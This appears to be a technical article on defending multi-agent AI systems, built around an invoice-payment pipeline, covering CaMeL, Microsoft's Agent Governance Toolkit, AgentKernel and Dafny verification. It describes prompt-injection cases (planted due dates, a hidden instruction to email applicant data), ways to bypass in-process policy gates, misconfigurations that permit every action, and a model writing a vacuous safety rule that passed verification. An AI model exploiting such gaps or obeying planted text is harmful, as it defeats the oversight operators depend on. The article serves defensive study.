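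Planted text can also affect which part of a program runs. Suppose the program pays invoices in order of their due dates and takes those dates from the invoices. A false date would move supplier 17's invoice to the front, even though the planner never read the note. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The attacker cannot add steps to the plan but can use false information to select among the existing ones. A due date looks harmless in itself, which fits a conclusion in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as its content.

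### How much useful work remains

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests found larger drops in performance on other kinds of work.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model had to plan in advance for every likely state of the screen, so its programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five on AgentDojo. Leading models kept at most 57% of the performance they had without the system.

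Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others, and first showed that protecting each agent separately is not enough. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database contents as untrusted, but then put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the email.

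The same thing could happen if the invoice-reading agent's summary became part of the payment agent's instructions. The researchers' solution, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and values keep their labels when they pass from one agent to another.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Change in task success, all five models | Change in task success, two strongest models |
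|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | −24.8 points | −14.3 points |

The attack rates come from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model. The task results come from a different benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment. Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search turns up something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its program already contains. This restriction should matter less for an invoice pipeline with four fixed stages than for a general assistant.

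The attacks were not especially strong. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because attackers in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues succeeded against every model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's data policies, as Foerster and colleagues did, so the results show how well CaMeL prevents outsiders from adding steps, but not how well its labels prevent leaks or false accounts.

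Other designs give up less flexibility. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels but chooses one action at a time, and its designers report a modest loss in completed tasks. Labels can also save people work. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked labels had the same completion rate as an agent that did not, but needed human intervention 1.5 to 2.6 times less often, presumably because an agent without labels needs approval for actions that labels would show to be safe.

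### When the labels are wrong

The protection depends on the interpreter attaching the right labels, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss some connections. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version has the same fault. It can occur in a few lines of code:

```
hold = False
if extract("is this invoice disputed?", invoice) == "yes":
    hold = True
```

If planted text makes the quarantined model return "no", the last line never runs. The variable `hold` stays `False` and keeps its label as trusted data, even though the invoice determined the outcome. A later policy check would treat the decision not to hold the payment as the company's own.

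The interpreter could instead label everything that depends on an untrusted condition as untrusted, including values left unchanged. That would close the gap, but more legitimate actions would fail the policy check. According to another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), deciding when a system can safely relax such labels is an open problem. In the invoice pipeline, the orchestrator can look up disputes in the company's own records instead of relying on the label for this decision.

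## What happens when the orchestrator is wrong or compromised

An attacker who controls the agent in the invoice pipeline can only propose a bad payment, but one who controls the orchestrator can record a match that never happened, mark the payment as approved and sign a scope for it. The executor would find a valid signature and pay. Researchers who tested compromised agents left the policy program and the executor intact, so their results don't cover a compromised orchestrator.

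### What the orchestrator has to protect

| What fails | What an attacker could do | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Issue a valid scope for any supplier and amount | A valid scope comes from the company |
| Policy store | Add an account or raise a limit | The gate enforces the company's rules |
| Authoritative state and saved checkpoints | Mark an invoice as matched, or a spent receipt as unused | Every stage ran, and each receipt works once |
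| Identity binding | Make the invoice agent look like the treasury's agent | The gate applies the right policy, and the log names the right agent |
| Code that mediates calls | Make the gate permit every payment | The checks run as the company wrote them |
| A route around the checks | Pay with a forgotten bank password | No check applies to payments on that route |

A checkpoint is a copy of the authoritative state that the orchestrator saves so that it can resume after an interruption. Even a genuine checkpoint can cause harm if it is out of date. Suppose the orchestrator pays supplier 17 at noon, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved at eleven. The restored state lists the match receipt as unused, so the orchestrator may issue a new scope and pay twice. Signing the checkpoint would not help, because the checkpoint was not forged. To prevent a second payment, the executor needs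 its own record of which invoices it has paid.

One failure can also cause others. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer between agents and their models, tools and storage. The system uses an agent's identity to decide how far to trust its messages, and uses that trust to decide what a tool may do. An error about identity can therefore lead to an overly broad permission. Each component rechecks the earlier claims, but the paper acknowledges that the outcomes still depend on one another. Anyone who stole the key of the central registry that issues identities could impersonate any agent.

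Keeping these assets in separate places limits the damage, which is why the stolen signing key was not enough in the experiment by Safin and colleagues.

### Mistakes and attacks

An orchestrator can authorise a bad payment without being compromised. If the finance department types a limit of €50,000 instead of €5,000, the gate will work as designed but enforce the wrong limit. Even with the correct limit of €5,000, a program that compares amounts as text, character by character, would allow a payment of €40,000 because 4 comes before 5.

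A mistaken orchestrator is easier to catch than a compromised one, because the €40,000 payment appears in its log and engineers can reproduce the fault in tests. A compromised orchestrator can leave the payment out of the log and behave correctly during tests. However, a supplier who discovers the fault in a mistaken orchestrator can exploit it without breaking into anything.

An attacker could take over the orchestrator with an administrator's stolen password or a tampered software update. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists package publishing as one of the toolkit's attack surfaces. The risks it lists as remaining after all the toolkit's defences include policies that are valid in form but too permissive.

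Zou and colleagues try to limit what any single policy mistake can do. They define an agent's effective permissions as

$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

where $S_{\text{dev}}$ is what the developer declared, $S_{\text{ops}}$ is what the operator granted and $S_{\text{ctx}}$ is what the current context allows. If the operator mistakenly lets the invoice agent edit the supplier register, the agent still cannot do so unless the developer's declaration includes it.

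A signature can prove what an earlier party in a chain of delegation declared, but ordinary code has to compare the two sets of limits, and that code can be faulty. Zou and colleagues therefore overstate what signatures do when they say that signatures, not policy evaluation, enforce the limits along the chain. Intersecting the sets also can't correct a mistake they all share. If all three sets allow payments to any supplier, so does the result. Zou and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their guarantees assume correct limits and tool declarations.

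### Settings that leave an agent unchecked

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April, is a set of open-source packages that check an agent's tool calls against a policy. Periculo carried out an outside red-team analysis, meaning that it looked for weaknesses as an attacker would. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* and its threat model describe what Periculo identified, along with the remedies:

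- Policy evaluator: if nobody has loaded a policy, it permits every action. In production, developers should use strict mode, which denies anything that no rule explicitly allows.
- Tool registration: a rule that names a tool does not apply if a developer registers the tool under a different name. Strict mode blocks names it does not recognise.
- Dashboard: it can show an agent as "governed" when the developer has installed the toolkit but loaded no rules. Two diagnostic commands show which rules are in force, and Microsoft was working on a warning at startup.

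An attacker can exploit these configuration risks even if the code has no flaws. The toolkit denies an action if evaluating the policy causes an error, so a damaged policy stops payments, but a missing policy lets them all through. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement has a safer default, because every call starts as denied. With either default, the company could have its pipeline propose a payment to an unregistered account each time it starts, and accept invoices only after the gate has refused that payment.

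### A language model as the orchestrator

The orchestrator in the invoice example is ordinary code that runs the four stages in a fixed order, and nothing written in an invoice can make it skip one. Other systems let a language model choose which agent to call next, which is useful when nobody can list the steps in advance. But if the invoice agent's summary repeats the planted note, a model acting as orchestrator may treat the payment as already approved. The company then needs something outside the orchestrator to limit it, just as it needed something outside the invoice agent to limit that agent.

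*The privilege boundary* says that in Quarry Systems' agora software, an AI orchestrator may give tasks to existing workers, follow their progress and cancel a task. Only people, or an automated release process whose changes people have reviewed, may define what a worker is and what it can access.

Quarry Systems gives three reasons for keeping the second group of operations away from the model. A worker's definition includes a setup script and the commands the worker may run, so planted text could lead the orchestrator to register a worker that runs an attacker's code. Text planted in a worker's standing instructions would affect every later task that worker does. And if the model handles a password while registering a worker, the password can end up in transcripts and logs.

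This division prevents a deceived orchestrator from creating new authority, but it can still misuse the workers it has. For example, the model could call a payment worker before the invoice is matched, or call it twice. In the invoice pipeline, the model could suggest the next stage while ordinary code keeps the authoritative state and checks the receipts. The model's mistakes would then cause delays, but payment would still require a match.

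The trust scores in Microsoft's toolkit could blur this boundary. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), on a Microsoft blog, describes how each agent's score places it in one of four rings. New agents start in the lowest ring and move up as their scores rise. The highest ring, for scores of at least 900 out of 1,000, gives an agent full system access and lets it modify policies. Companies can change the rings and thresholds, and a company that uses agents to pay invoices should make sure that none can reach a ring with power over policy, because an agent that has made correct payments for a year can still be misled by a note planted in the next invoice.

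A language model used in the gate also becomes part of the trusted computing base. AgentKernel uses one model to filter incoming text and another to judge whether an ambiguous or high-impact action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well either would withstand attack, and they ask whether fixed rules and operating-system limits could replace the second. The models in Jing's tests performed poorly, which is a reason to prefer fixed rules wherever they can express the condition.

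### A gate in the agent's own process

An operating system stops one running program, or process, from changing another's memory, but it does not separate the parts of a single process. If the gate is a library that the agent's program loads, the two share memory. Python lets code replace a function while the program is running, so other code in the process could swap the payment check for one that permits everything. It could also call the payment tool directly.

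Zou and colleagues criticize Microsoft's toolkit because its core policy engine is a library inside the agent's process, so a compromised agent could change the policy or skip the check. They found similar weaknesses in AIOS, a system for scheduling agents. By their reading of its code, AIOS runs agents in the same process as the component that manages them, and its network interface has no authentication.

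How much this matters depends on what the attacker controls. If the planted note only leads the model to request the wrong payment, the surrounding program still passes that request to the gate, which can refuse it. To bypass the gate, the attacker must run code inside the process, perhaps through a malicious plug-in or a tool that executes Python written by the model. An attacker has many more ways to do this with a coding agent than with an invoice agent that can only read a file, search for orders and draft a payment.

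Microsoft's documentation describes the same limit. It classifies the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than isolation by an operating-system kernel or hardware, and recommends adding containers, network rules and access management underneath to catch escape attempts. In a post from May, Microsoft (2026) also says the toolkit works "in the same process" as the agent. Microsoft is less careful in its launch post, where it invites readers to think of the policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents", although a kernel is separated from ordinary programs in a way that a library is not.

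Companies can run Microsoft's engine separately from the agent. mosiddi describes deploying it as a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's and communicates with it over a local network connection. The agent then cannot edit the engine's memory, but the bank password still has to stay outside the agent's container, and the network has to block other routes to the bank.

The toolkit does not manage credentials for the company. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which does not involve email. Anyone who compromises the agent during the second task also gains access to email. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk.

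Separation adds a delay, but it is negligible when processing an invoice. According to Microsoft, evaluating a policy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is the only overhead when everything runs in one process. When agents communicate across a network, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly for cryptography and network delays.

AgentKernel is meant to close the other routes too. Agents reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters, and hold no credentials. Before a tool starts, the system lists the files and network addresses the tool may use and installs that list in the Linux kernel with eBPF, a facility for running small checking programs there. Any process the tool starts inherits the same limits. Suppose an outside vendor's payment tool accepts correct arguments but also sends invoice data to another server. A gate that reads only the arguments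 would miss this, but the kernel should block the connection because that server would not be on the list. eBPF has limited availability on macOS and Windows, so those systems need a substitute.

The criticism of Microsoft could also apply to AgentKernel. Zou and colleagues let companies embed it as a library and say agents still couldn't bypass it, because they would have no credentials or direct connections. That would be true if the library only forwarded requests to a separate program, but if it held the bank password itself, other code in the same process could read it. AgentKernel is also largely an argument for a design so far. Its developers haven't yet measured its speed or resistance to attack under realistic conditions, and they did the ratings comparing it with competing systems themselves.

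### Separate keys and a second check

A company can move its signing keys into a separate service so that a compromised orchestrator cannot copy them. AgentKernel does this for agents by giving the agent's program a handle for requesting signatures, but never the key. In the invoice pipeline, the orchestrator would ask the service to sign each payment scope.

An attacker who controls the orchestrator could still request a scope that names the wrong supplier, and a signing service that doesn't check requests would sign it. The separation helps once the company locks the attacker out of the orchestrator, because the attacker can then no longer obtain new signatures. With a stolen key, the attacker could keep signing scopes until every executor stopped accepting that key.

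The executor can also check the payment itself. It could read the account from the supplier register, keep its own total for the day, and require a match receipt signed with a key that only the matching code can use. A compromised orchestrator could still block payments, but it would also have to get an attacker's account into the register before it could send €4,800 there.

This protection depends on the executor getting its facts from a source other than the orchestrator. If it relies on the orchestrator to confirm that the invoice has a match, the second check adds nothing. If both components load their limits from the same policy store, both will enforce the mistaken limit of €50,000. Every added check also makes the executor larger, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the mechanism completely.

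### Settings that nobody can change during a run

Quarry Systems enforces its division of work by giving the AI orchestrator no access to privileged operations. The server that the orchestrator uses offers nine functions, none of which can register or assign a worker. Three of them look up existing workers and settings, and return only names, dates and digests, never prompt contents or passwords.

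An automated test lists the server's functions before each release and stops the release if they differ from the approved nine. Without this test, a developer might add a registration function for convenience and unintentionally remove the boundary.

The test compares names, so it would not detect a change in what an approved function does. The orchestrator could also get around the test if it could read a file containing an administrator's credentials. The people who review new workers can also approve a bad one. Fixing the settings in advance makes the pipeline slower to adapt, because a new kind of worker has to wait for a person's review and a release. This would seldom matter in the invoice pipeline, because its four stages rarely change.

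### Logs and hardware attestation

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. In a hash chain, one common design, each entry $e_i$ has a digest that also depends on the entry before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Microsoft's toolkit keeps audit records in which editing an entry changes its digest and every later one. As with the transparency log for manifests, the company has to keep a recent digest where the orchestrator cannot change it.

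The log shows that an entry has not changed, but the entry may have been false from the start. A compromised orchestrator could record a payment to supplier 17, send the money elsewhere, and still produce a consistent chain. Even an accurate log may leave out the result. Microsoft's log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify what happened afterwards. To confirm a payment, the company making it would have to compare the log with its bank statements.

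Hardware attestation can provide evidence of which program is running. A processor that supports it computes a digest of the program loaded into a protected area, then signs the digest with a key that the program cannot extract. Before accepting any scopes, the executor could compare this digest with the digest of the orchestrator the company approved, since a tampered version would have a different one.

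The protected area can also hold keys. AgentKernel has an option to keep an agent's identity key there, which makes the key harder to extract even if someone takes over the operating system. The documentation menu of Microsoft's *Changelog* also lists a decision on hardware-protected key storage, but this does not show that the feature is finished.

Attestation still relies on the processor and its manufacturer. Zou and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or power use that reveal secrets) from their security claims. A correct digest also doesn't show that the program works correctly, so the orchestrator that compares amounts as text would pass attestation every time.

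### A proof that covers every model output

Engineers can test the amount limit with a few hundred payments and still miss the one that exposes a fault. A mathematical proof can cover every possible payment. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves rules of this kind in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks proofs about programs.

The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no code inside it. The verifier receives only the type of value the procedure returns, so the proof must hold for every possible value of that type. In the invoice pipeline, the type could include a "pay" action with any supplier and any amount. The model might return a payment of €4,800 to supplier 17, a payment of €1 million to supplier 23, or ten thousand payments in a row. The proof would cover all of these without assuming anything about the model's training or intentions.

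The proof first needs an abstract specification, a simplified description of what the program may do. Here its state could be a single number, the total paid today. Each action leads to an event, which is either a payment or "no effect" if the program refuses. A safety rule

$$\Pi(s, a, e, s')$$

relates the state before ($s$), the action ($a$), the event ($e$) and the state after ($s'$). It might require that no payment exceed €5,000 and that the new total stay within €10,000. The verifier checks that the specification obeys this rule for every sequence of actions.

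The second part is an operational model, which describes how the program works in more detail. It might store a list of payments instead of a total. A relation $R$ connects the two descriptions: a total $s_M$ and a list $s_I$ are related if the payments in the list add up to the total. Refinement then requires three things:

1. The starting states are related, as an empty list and a total of zero are.
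2. Whenever the states are related and the operational model takes a step, the specification can take a step with the same action, a corresponding event, and states that are again related.
3. If the specification's step is safe, so is the corresponding step of the operational model.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$s_M\,R\,s_I \;\text{ and }\; s_I \xrightarrow{\,a/e_I\,} s_I' \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists\, s_M', e_M:\; s_M \xrightarrow{\,a/e_M\,} s_M',\;\; s_M'\,R\,s_I',\;\; e_M\,Q\,e_I$$

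where $Q$ relates corresponding events. Suppose the program sends a payment but forgets to add it to the list. The total in the specification rises, the list stays the same, and the states are no longer related. The proof fails, and Dafny reports it.

If the conditions hold, every run of the operational model has a matching run of the specification. The specification is safe whatever the AI model returns, so the operational model is too. To apply this result to actual money, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and corresponds to an event in the proof. They call this effect exclusivity. It is the same requirement as complete mediation, and the proof does not establish it.

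### What Moon and Varshney verified

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework that runs agents as a graph of steps. Their version has four kinds of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

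Moon and Varshney made four runs across two example workflows, one that reads files and one that searches for documents. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow. They believe this is the first such verification of an agent framework. The three rules are all simpler than those of the invoice pipeline, where a decision can depend on the supplier register, earlier payments and a manager's approval.

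Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it, but it cannot check whether the proven statement is useful. A model that can read the program might write a rule that just describes what the program already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the safety rule without access to the program. They also deliberately damaged each proof and required Dafny to reject the damaged versions.

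In comparison runs where the model could read the program, a useless rule got through. The document workflow was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for safety rules had fields for files and tools and none for documents. The model left the list of tool calls empty, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was automatically true. The proof passed every check, although no rule restricted the documents. When the model could not read the program, it treated documents as tool calls, and the rule did restrict them.

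The same thing could happen with a rule that every payment on a list goes to a registered account. If the program keeps its payments somewhere else, the list is always empty and the rule always holds. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something that can occur.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof concerns the operational model, which omits timing, hardware faults and simultaneous actions. Because the proof handles actions one at a time, it would not reveal the kind of overspending that Khan found among agents sharing a budget.

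The code that turns the model's text into a typed action is also outside the proof. If it misreads "€48,00" as €4,800, the verified program receives a well-formed payment within the limit and lets it through. The other trusted parts include the safety policy, the relations between the two descriptions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. If the policy set the limit at €50,000 instead of €5,000, the program could still be proved to follow it.

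The published theorem requires every file path to start with the workspace path. This keeps the agent inside the workspace only if the program resolves paths before comparing them, because a path can start with the workspace path and then lead back out.

The choice of actions matters as much as the proof. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the verifier can prove that the agent uses only permitted actions, but the agent can still do almost anything. The invoice pipeline suits the method because it needs few actions. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on frameworks with dozens of actions.

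A proof also doesn't protect a signing key or prevent someone from replacing the verified program. Attestation could help with replacement by showing whether the running program is the one the engineers verified, but faults in the layers below the program would remain. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in April 2026 after nearly a decade and let programs gain privileges they should not have had. They recommend also running the verified program in a sandbox to limit the damage from such faults.

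Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable AI cannot defeat a verified layer through its interface, because the proof already covers everything the AI can return. This is correct within the proof's assumptions. But the AI could still look for a difference between the operational model and the running software, or for a route the engineers forgot, and a more capable AI would probably be better at finding either.
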